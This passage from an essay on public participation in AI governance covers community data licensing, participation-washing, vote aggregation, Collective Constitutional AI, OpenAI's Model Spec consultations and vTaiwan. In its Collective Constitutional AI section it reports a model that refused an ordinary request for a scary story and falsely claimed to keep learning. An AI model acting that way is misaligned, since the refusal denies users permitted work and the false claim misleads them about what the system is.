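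The reasoning was that whoever builds the tools will shape the future of the language. A company with no connection to the language might build a voice assistant that pronounces words badly, and children might then learn those pronunciations.

Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people working on machine translation for African languages, instead let anyone join, and its members produced tests of translation quality for 39 African languages. Sharing helps researchers who could never have gathered the material alone, but Birhane and colleagues warn that companies with more data and computing power could take most of the benefit. The Māori approach guards against this but gives up some of the useful work that outsiders might have done. Which approach is better depends on how much a community has to fear from outsiders, which its members are best placed to judge.

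### Three organizations write their own licenses

In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three disability organizations that wanted AI image generators to portray their members better. The organizations represent people with visual impairments or dwarfism, and each had collected 400 photographs. People have long used pictures of disabled people to mock them, and some have recently sold sexual content using AI-generated influencers with Down syndrome.

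The researchers interviewed each organization's project leader about how it made decisions, taught all three about copyright in a 90-minute webinar, and then took each through a worksheet for writing a license, the conditions on which the owner of a work lets others use it. The leaders chose between two standard licenses from Creative Commons, an organization that publishes free licenses, and added their own terms.

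All three chose the version that requires users to give credit and to share anything they make on the same terms. Their additions differed:

- A Kenyan organization for people with visual impairments allowed AI training and research but banned changes to the photographs. Many of its members are children, and people had turned pictures of disabled people into memes.
- Another organization accepted a wide range of uses, including AI development, but ruled out surveillance, discriminatory profiling and attempts to identify the people shown.
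- An organization for people with dwarfism banned use by the media, for-profit organizations, the entertainment industry and drug companies. It had long refused to help market treatments, and its license states, "we do not wish to be altered or changed".

A general survey of disabled people would probably have missed the ban on drug companies, because the ban comes from one community's history. Someone outside that community might have listed medical research as an obviously good use.

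The leaders doubted that anyone would enforce the terms. One asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would comply, and who would check. A small charity can't monitor every model that trains on its pictures. The added terms may also conflict with the standard license they are attached to, which lets people alter a work and use it commercially. A developer who recognized the standard license and read no further could break the added terms without knowing it.

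A community can also exclude some of its own members. One person from each organization made the final choices, and only two of these three people belonged to the community they represented. The leader of one organization said that members from long-established families could "pull extra weight". A company that hands authority to an organization does transfer power, but the organization then faces the same questions about who takes part.

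### Consent, licenses and the right to refuse

Consent, licenses and refusal protect people at different points. Consent is one person's permission to use their own information. It works badly when the information concerns a group, because a speaker who agrees to be recorded can't agree for everyone else who shares the language. Consent also means little if refusing has bad consequences. For example, a claimant who thinks saying no could delay a payment will probably say yes.

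The disability organizations had a great deal of freedom over the license terms, which govern what others do with the photographs once their owners have decided to share them. But the organizations' agreement with the researchers, which paid them for their time, already called for them to publish the photographs.

The right to refuse comes earlier and is the strongest of the three, because it covers whether the project goes ahead. The Māori community used it against companies. Birhane and colleagues count collective refusal, dissent and silent protest as forms of participation. By that definition, the Canadian groups that boycotted their government's consultation were also participating.

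In the county, a claimants' organization could have all three protections. Each claimant would decide whether to share their case file. The organization would set conditions for the vendor's use of the files, and could withhold all of them if the vendor refused. As with a survey, no one's benefits should depend on their decision.

### Participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) extended the criticism of participation-washing to AI in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They feared that researchers who wanted to make AI fairer would use participation as a quick fix and end up exploiting the people they invited. This had already happened in other fields. In international development, for example, powerful agencies had manufactured the consent of local communities and then claimed to have it.

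Sloane and colleagues' 2022 version separates three kinds of participation, each of which can go wrong in its own way:

- Work. People label pictures, solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and correct a system's mistakes, usually without pay or any idea that they are improving a product. They should know about it, be able to opt out and get paid.
- Consultation. Designers ask people for advice over a short period. This turns into a performance when an official needs to have held a workshop but has no intention of using what people say.
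- Justice. Designers and communities work together for years to change who has power. A company can borrow this language without giving anything up.

Participation-washing is easier to detect by checking for records that an honest process could provide. Mushkani's atlas sets the minimum as the stage at which people took part, who they were, which decisions they could influence and how their input became a decision. Sloane and colleagues' complaints suggest also checking whether people could refuse and whether they received anything in return. Timing matters too, because a workshop held after the county has signed the contract can't influence the purchase.

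An organizer can fail this test in good faith. Colombia's science ministry, for example, may have used the comments on its AI roadmap, as it said, but kept poor records. The atlas treats such claims as insufficiently documented. This is fairer than calling them false, and it still gives the organizer no credit for participation that nobody can check.

Critics disagree about how much influence is enough. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe participation-washing as inviting people "without real decision-making power or follow-through". Under a strict reading, almost every survey, listening session and advisory assembly would count as participation-washing, even useful ones such as the conversations that gave Madison's police commission some of its interview questions.

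Limited influence can still be worthwhile if the organizer states the limits honestly. Sloane and colleagues themselves accept short consultations where nothing longer is feasible, provided that organizers design them for the particular setting. The county could tell claimants that the elected board will decide whether to buy the software, and that the county wants their help only with the letters that explain a refusal. Claimants could then decide whether improving the letters was worth an evening of their time. The consultation would be participation-washing if the county later announced that claimants had helped to choose the software.

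Being honest about the limits of participation doesn't justify every limit. A county that truthfully offers claimants a say over the letters, year after year, while the software keeps stopping valid payments, still excludes them from the decision that matters most to them. Birhane and colleagues add that participation run by a private company can't replace democratic government, however well the company runs it. Claimants who want the software gone may do better to take their case to the elected board than to accept another invitation from the vendor.

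## Conflicting values and the rules written for AI models

Some residents want the county to remove its benefits software, and others want it to check every claim. Better recruitment can get both groups to take part, but their demands will still conflict. AI companies have the same problem on a larger scale, because a rule about what a chatbot may say applies to everyone who uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public to help with such rules.

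### What people disagree about

A dispute over the software could be about facts, interests or values:

| Kind of disagreement | Example | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | How many honest claims does the software flag? | An audit |
| Interests | Who goes without money while the county investigates? | A bargain or compensation |
| Values | How many false accusations are acceptable for each fraud caught? | Discussion, but often only in part |

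To tell these apart, the county could ask people what they would want if the software wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest claims, and then if it flagged 10 percent. An audit could settle the question for someone who would accept the software at 1 percent but not at 10. Someone who would accept it if the county kept paying during investigations has an interest to protect. An audit won't persuade someone who thinks a machine shouldn't judge poor people, whatever its error rate.

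Discussion can help even when values conflict, because people may discover that they misunderstood one another or think of a new option. Some conflict will often remain, as Mouffe warned, and smarter software won't remove it. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that intelligence alone can't decide which ethical trade-offs to make, so people need written rules they can debate.

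Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, draw a similar distinction for chatbots. A request may be hard because two aims conflict, because the people affected disagree, or because the model lacks information. They tested four models on 91 such requests, and only 13.7 percent of the responses recognized the difficulty and dealt with it properly. They wrote the requests to expose this failure, so the figure doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use. The distinction is still useful because a clarifying question can elicit a missing fact but can't settle a dispute between two groups.

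### Three ways to count the same votes

When people still disagree, the result depends partly on the aggregation rule, the procedure that combines many views into one. Suppose 100 residents vote on four statements. Group A has 70 people, who mostly want faster processing, and group B has 30, who mostly live on benefits.

| Statement | Support in A | Support in B | Support overall | A × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
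| X: Use AI to screen every claim | 95% | 10% | 69.5% | 0.095 |
| Y: Use AI only if a caseworker signs every refusal | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |
| Z: Never stop a payment because of an AI score | 10% | 95% | 35.5% | 0.095 |
| W: The software should be fair | 98% | 98% | 98% | 0.96 |

More people support X (69.5 percent) than Y (65 percent). But almost all of X's support comes from group A, and the people who depend on the payments overwhelmingly reject it.

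Polis, the opinion-mapping software, can rank statements differently. Once it has grouped the residents who vote alike, it multiplies the estimated share of each group that agrees:

group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees) × …

The score runs from 0, when at least one group does not agree at all, to 1, when everyone agrees. Y now scores much higher than X, at 0.42 to 0.095.

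Multiplying protects group B from X but doesn't help it get Z. X and Z have the same score, although X has nearly twice as many supporters, because the formula ignores group size. Group B could block X just as effectively with three members as with 30. Having more groups also lowers the score. A statement with 65 percent support in every group scores 0.42 if there are two groups but only 0.12 if there are five.

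A proportional slate, a list that gives each group a share of the places, treats Z better. The Method of Equal Shares, designed for dividing public budgets, is one way to build such a list. Suppose the county has room for ten rules. Each resident gets 10 credits, each rule costs 100, and people pay only for rules they support. The method splits the cost of the most popular rule equally among its supporters, then does the same for the next most popular, and so on. All four statements get in, and each supporter of Z pays about 2.8 credits. Group B has 300 credits in total, enough for three rules that nobody else wants.

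Bland statements do well under all three rules. W wins the majority vote and has the highest product, yet it doesn't settle what "fair" means. On a proportional slate, seven statements like W would use about 210 of group B's 300 credits, leaving too few to add even one rule that only its own members support.

The method has worked in practice, though not yet on rules for AI. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes how a randomly selected committee in Winterthur, Switzerland, used it to allocate 190,000 francs, half of a culture budget. The method spread the money a little more evenly among the voters' choices than funding the most popular projects would have. In a survey afterward, 62 percent of the committee members who answered called it very fair and 23 percent called it somewhat fair.

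A city can fund both a choir and a film festival, but the rules for one piece of software have to work together. X and Z are compatible if the software screens every claim and a person decides whether to stop a payment. If group B had demanded no AI screening, no slate could have included both. None of the three rules measures how strongly people feel, since a claimant who fears losing the rent money and a neighbor with a mild preference each click "agree" once.

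### Collective Constitutional AI

The first full attempt to turn public votes into a working language model was Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. It built on Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, in which a model compares possible answers against a list of written principles, the constitution, and learns to produce the kind that fits them better. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the steps:

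1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region. They had to have both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people who hadn't sent in too much spam in the pilots.
2. The team posted 21 example statements on Polis. Participants voted on others' statements before adding their own, and in all they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
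3. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and ones that training couldn't carry out, leaving 275.
4. Polis found two opinion groups. The team took the statements with the highest group-aware consensus until it had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution.
5. The team merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which gave 75 principles.
6. It trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping the data and settings the same.

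The cutoff for the constitution was a score of 0.723. With two groups, a statement could reach that score with about 85 percent support in each, or with unanimous support in one and at least 72 percent in the other. Statement Y, the compromise that won under Polis's formula, would have fallen far short.

The process left out some of the hardest conflicts. One statement asked the AI to put the common good before individual rights, and another asked it to put individual liberty before collective welfare. Both failed because the groups did not agree on them. Huang and colleagues report low polarization and suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". That is too hopeful because, as they acknowledge, people can agree that an AI should be fair and still disagree about almost every case.

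About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Some of the public's principles were almost empty, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities" or the "most acceptable" one. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own form of citizen deliberation, takes such statements as a sign that participants knew too little about the task and language models. Better briefing would probably have helped, but a formula that rewards statements nobody opposes would still have favored bland ones.

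### How the two models differed

The models were about equally capable, but they didn't behave identically:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The last two rows use Elo, a rating system from chess. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53 of 100 comparisons, so its advantage on harmlessness was small. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out information. The improvement was comparatively large on disability, which fits the public's principle on that subject. However, the team trained only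 one model on each constitution, so other training runs might have given somewhat different gaps.

The model trained on the public's principles also matched the public's political opinions less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for an impartial AI, which is different from one that shares their views.

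Some principles had effects that their supporters may not have expected. One was to prefer the "least scary" response, and the model refused a user's request for a scary story about death. Another favored responses that showed signs of learning from mistakes. When a user asked whether it could learn new things, the model replied that it was continuously learning and getting smarter. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution correctly replied that its knowledge didn't change. The public's constitution also required truthfulness, but nobody had decided which principle should come first. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and say that future work will need "much more human input and care".

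Anthropic directly adopted little of the public's input. Ovadya and colleagues noted that it later used one of the public's principles in a released model. The team published its data and method, and suggested that a future project show people examples of a model's behavior so they could see what a principle meant in practice. OpenAI's next study did something similar.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

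OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, pilot studies with around 1,000 people informed some changes to an earlier version, though the company said they didn't yet reflect broad perspectives.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger effort from August of that year. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person saw five to 20 requests to a chatbot on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and wrote down what a good response should do.

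OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure comes from comparing participants' rankings with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, which leaves much open. It doesn't mean that 80 percent of people approve of the Spec, which participants weren't required to read. OpenAI also points out that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with people partly for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

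OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and checked whether they brought the rankings closer to participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked them against people's written reasons. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method had missed this. However, one researcher couldn't use the second method with a million participants, because there would be too many comments to read.

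OpenAI's staff then decided what to do with the proposals. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, lists three outcomes:

| What participants favored | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience | Adopted, as a clarification | The existing wording was unclear |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | It could allow political targeting on a large scale |
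| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and product work |

This is a better record than most consultations leave, because it shows what the company refused as well as what it accepted. The refusal also had a reasonable basis, because participants judged one response at a time. A persuasive letter to one voter looks harmless, but participants were not asked to consider someone sending a different version to each of ten million voters.

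But OpenAI didn't take the proposals back to participants before deciding. Some might have agreed with the refusal once they heard the reason, and others might have suggested a narrower rule, such as a limit on how many tailored messages one user can produce. Going back to them was feasible, since 685 of the original participants later returned for a follow-up study.

### Keeping the disagreement in the data

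That follow-up was part of *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that OpenAI published in January 2026. The researchers used the criteria that participants had written or rated for 986 requests. Participants had scored each criterion from −10 (the model should avoid this) to +10 (the model should do this).

Hitzig and colleagues made two versions of CoVal. CoVal-full has about 15 criteria per request, including ones that conflict, while CoVal-core has at most four, chosen because they are highly rated and compatible. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full version is that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. The criteria in the core version are a neutral tone, cited evidence, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. The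 core version is easier to use, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted the religious context.

The full version also has to turn conflicting criteria into a single score if anyone wants to compare models. For each criterion that a response meets, the score adds

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

A criterion that one person rates 8 adds 8, and one that 16 people rate 8 on average adds 16. Sixteen times as many people count only twice as much, which gives unusual views more weight than a simple total would. But participants never saw the criteria that others had written in, so only the person who wrote each one rated it. If one person wrote in the request for Islamic context, nobody can tell whether many others would have agreed with it.

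To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new responses to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking about 75 percent of the time. A score can therefore predict the average fairly well but often be wrong about the person using the chatbot. The full and core versions ranked pairs of responses the same way about 90 percent of the time, so removing the conflicting criteria hardly changed the scores, and the disagreement is visible only in the criteria themselves.

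Disagreement may also be useful in training. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses to requests about gender. Raters differed in 85 percent of cases, including those where they were only one point apart on a five-point scale. Men rated the responses as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Models trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53 percent more than models trained on the majority's view. Part of that advantage may come from more data, since a majority vote turns about three ratings of each response into one. The result is still evidence that developers do not have to remove disagreement to get a safe model.

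### vTaiwan adds a discussion

Participants in the Anthropic and OpenAI projects never talked to one another. vTaiwan, a citizen-led process that has worked with Taiwan's government since 2014, combined opinion mapping with a meeting. Participants in its December 2024 workshop discussed what Taiwan should consider when regulating AI, while the government was preparing a basic law on it.

Yang and Bachmann describe a process that began with 104 people voting on Polis, which sorted them into five groups. The organizers brought the five statements that most divided these groups to a meeting of 44 people in Taipei, some of whom hadn't voted online. Participants rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), heard from people on different sides, and rated it again.

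The results varied by subject. The average rating for having governments stop AI from reinforcing stereotypes rose from −0.17 to 0.69, moving the group from slight opposition to support. On whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, 53 percent of voters changed their answer, and the average rating fell from −0.03 to −0.34. Only 30 percent changed their answer on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, and opinions stayed almost as far apart as before.

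One possible explanation is that disclosure raises practical questions that a knowledgeable speaker can answer, such as what a company would have to reveal, while trust in markets is closer to a basic value. The workshop had no control group, so its results can't confirm this. Participants were also self-selected, and the live display of results may have drawn them toward the prevailing opinion. Some complained about how the organizers worded the statements.

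vTaiwan used the Polis votes to find disagreements worth discussing in a meeting, whereas the Anthropic team used its votes to find agreement and discarded the rest. The county could follow vTaiwan by skipping W and spending the evening on X and Z. Yang and Bachmann say vTaiwan has contributed to 26 pieces of legislation, but they don't trace any provision of the AI law to this workshop.

### Living with a conflict that lasts

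Discussion may leave the two sides roughly where they began, and somebody still has to decide what the software does. There are four main ways to respond:

| Response | Where it works best | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One compromise rule | Everyone has to live under the same rule | It may be vague, or the same people may lose each time |
| Several defaults | The choice mainly affects the person making it | Other people may bear the cost |
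| Local rules | Communities differ and the effects stay local | A local majority may impose its views on a local minority |
| Recorded dissent | A decision can't wait, but someone can reopen it later | Officials may file the objections and forget them |

OpenAI's decision on political content is a compromise. A user can get a persuasive essay for a general audience but not one tailored to a particular group. This rule gives each side something and is specific enough to check, unlike a rule that the model be "responsible" about politics. The Habermas Machine's group statements are also compromises, and they risk being vague in the same way.

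Offering several sets of defaults suits questions such as how blunt a chatbot should be. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that it might one day do this, with each set reflecting different values. By March 2026, it was distinguishing hard rules, which no user could change, from defaults, which let users change the tone or even ask for a particular point of view. But somebody still has to decide which rules are hard, and the same conflict arises over that decision. The county could let claimants choose between quick AI screening and a slower review by a caseworker. This would satisfy many people in both groups, as long as the county didn't treat choosing the caseworker as suspicious.

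Local rules allow a community to follow its own values. There is no special reason to apply principles approved by 1,002 Americans to a user in Kenya, and Huang and colleagues say that other populations might choose differently. But people within a country rarely all agree, as the criteria on polygyny show, and a Senegalese woman who objects to the practice might be worse off under a rule written by her country's majority than under a global one. Local rules also do little about harms that cross borders, such as when an operator in one country aims a disinformation campaign at voters in another.

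Recording dissent takes the least effort of these responses and can be combined with the others. If the county adopts Y, it could publish group B's case for Z and agree to reopen the decision if the number of wrongly stopped payments reaches a set limit. That limit gives group B another chance to win, whereas publishing the objection alone only shows that the county knew about it.

### Who sets the questions and who can say no

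Critics of these projects object more to the company's control over the rest of the process than to the counting rules. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) covers projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. In the Anthropic project, the team based the length of the public's constitution on the number of ideas in the company's own. OpenAI chose the requests that participants saw. Neither company asked whether it should build the model, how fast it should release the next one or whom it should sell to.

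The Odyssean Institute makes this argument most fully. It says that OpenAI used its earlier grant program to explore how AI could improve democracy when it should have explored how to develop AI democratically, and so assumed that AI belonged in democracy. The public's constitution affected only one part of a model's training and left every other choice to Anthropic. OpenAI took a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense without any comparable public process. The institute concludes that such projects look a lot like market research.

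That charge only partly fits OpenAI's study. Participants wanted tailored political content and adult erotica, and OpenAI refused one request and postponed the other. A company that cared only about pleasing customers would have been quicker to provide both. But these decisions also support the complaint about power, because participants could not appeal them.

OpenAI says that it publishes the Model Spec so that outsiders can criticize it, and that it has made many changes in response to public feedback. It also says that a broad group of its own staff gives final approval. Publication lets anyone criticize specific rules and notice when they change, but it doesn't give outsiders a vote on them.

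OpenAI also argues that some decisions need expertise and an understanding of the risks that a person ranking four responses lacks. It says that the higher a rule ranks in the Spec, the less likely it is to adopt a public proposal about it. The need for expertise is a good reason to let someone block dangerous proposals, but it doesn't explain why that should always be the company. An outside panel with access to safety experts and no product to sell could also have weighed the danger of mass political targeting.

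Huang and colleagues concede much of the criticism. They say their method doesn't address public input into a company's organization or governance, and that it could do harm if it distracted people from that work. They present it as a small and imperfect step, which is fair for a research project with 1,002 participants. That defense is weaker when a company runs its third or fourth such exercise and still keeps every decision to itself.

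A company could give up some control without letting survey results determine its safety rules. An independent body could choose the questions, and the company could publish its grounds for rejecting proposals before it sees the answers. For example, OpenAI could have told participants at the start that it would reject any proposal that made mass manipulation easier. Participants could then have debated whether tailored political messages did so, and an outside panel could have decided.
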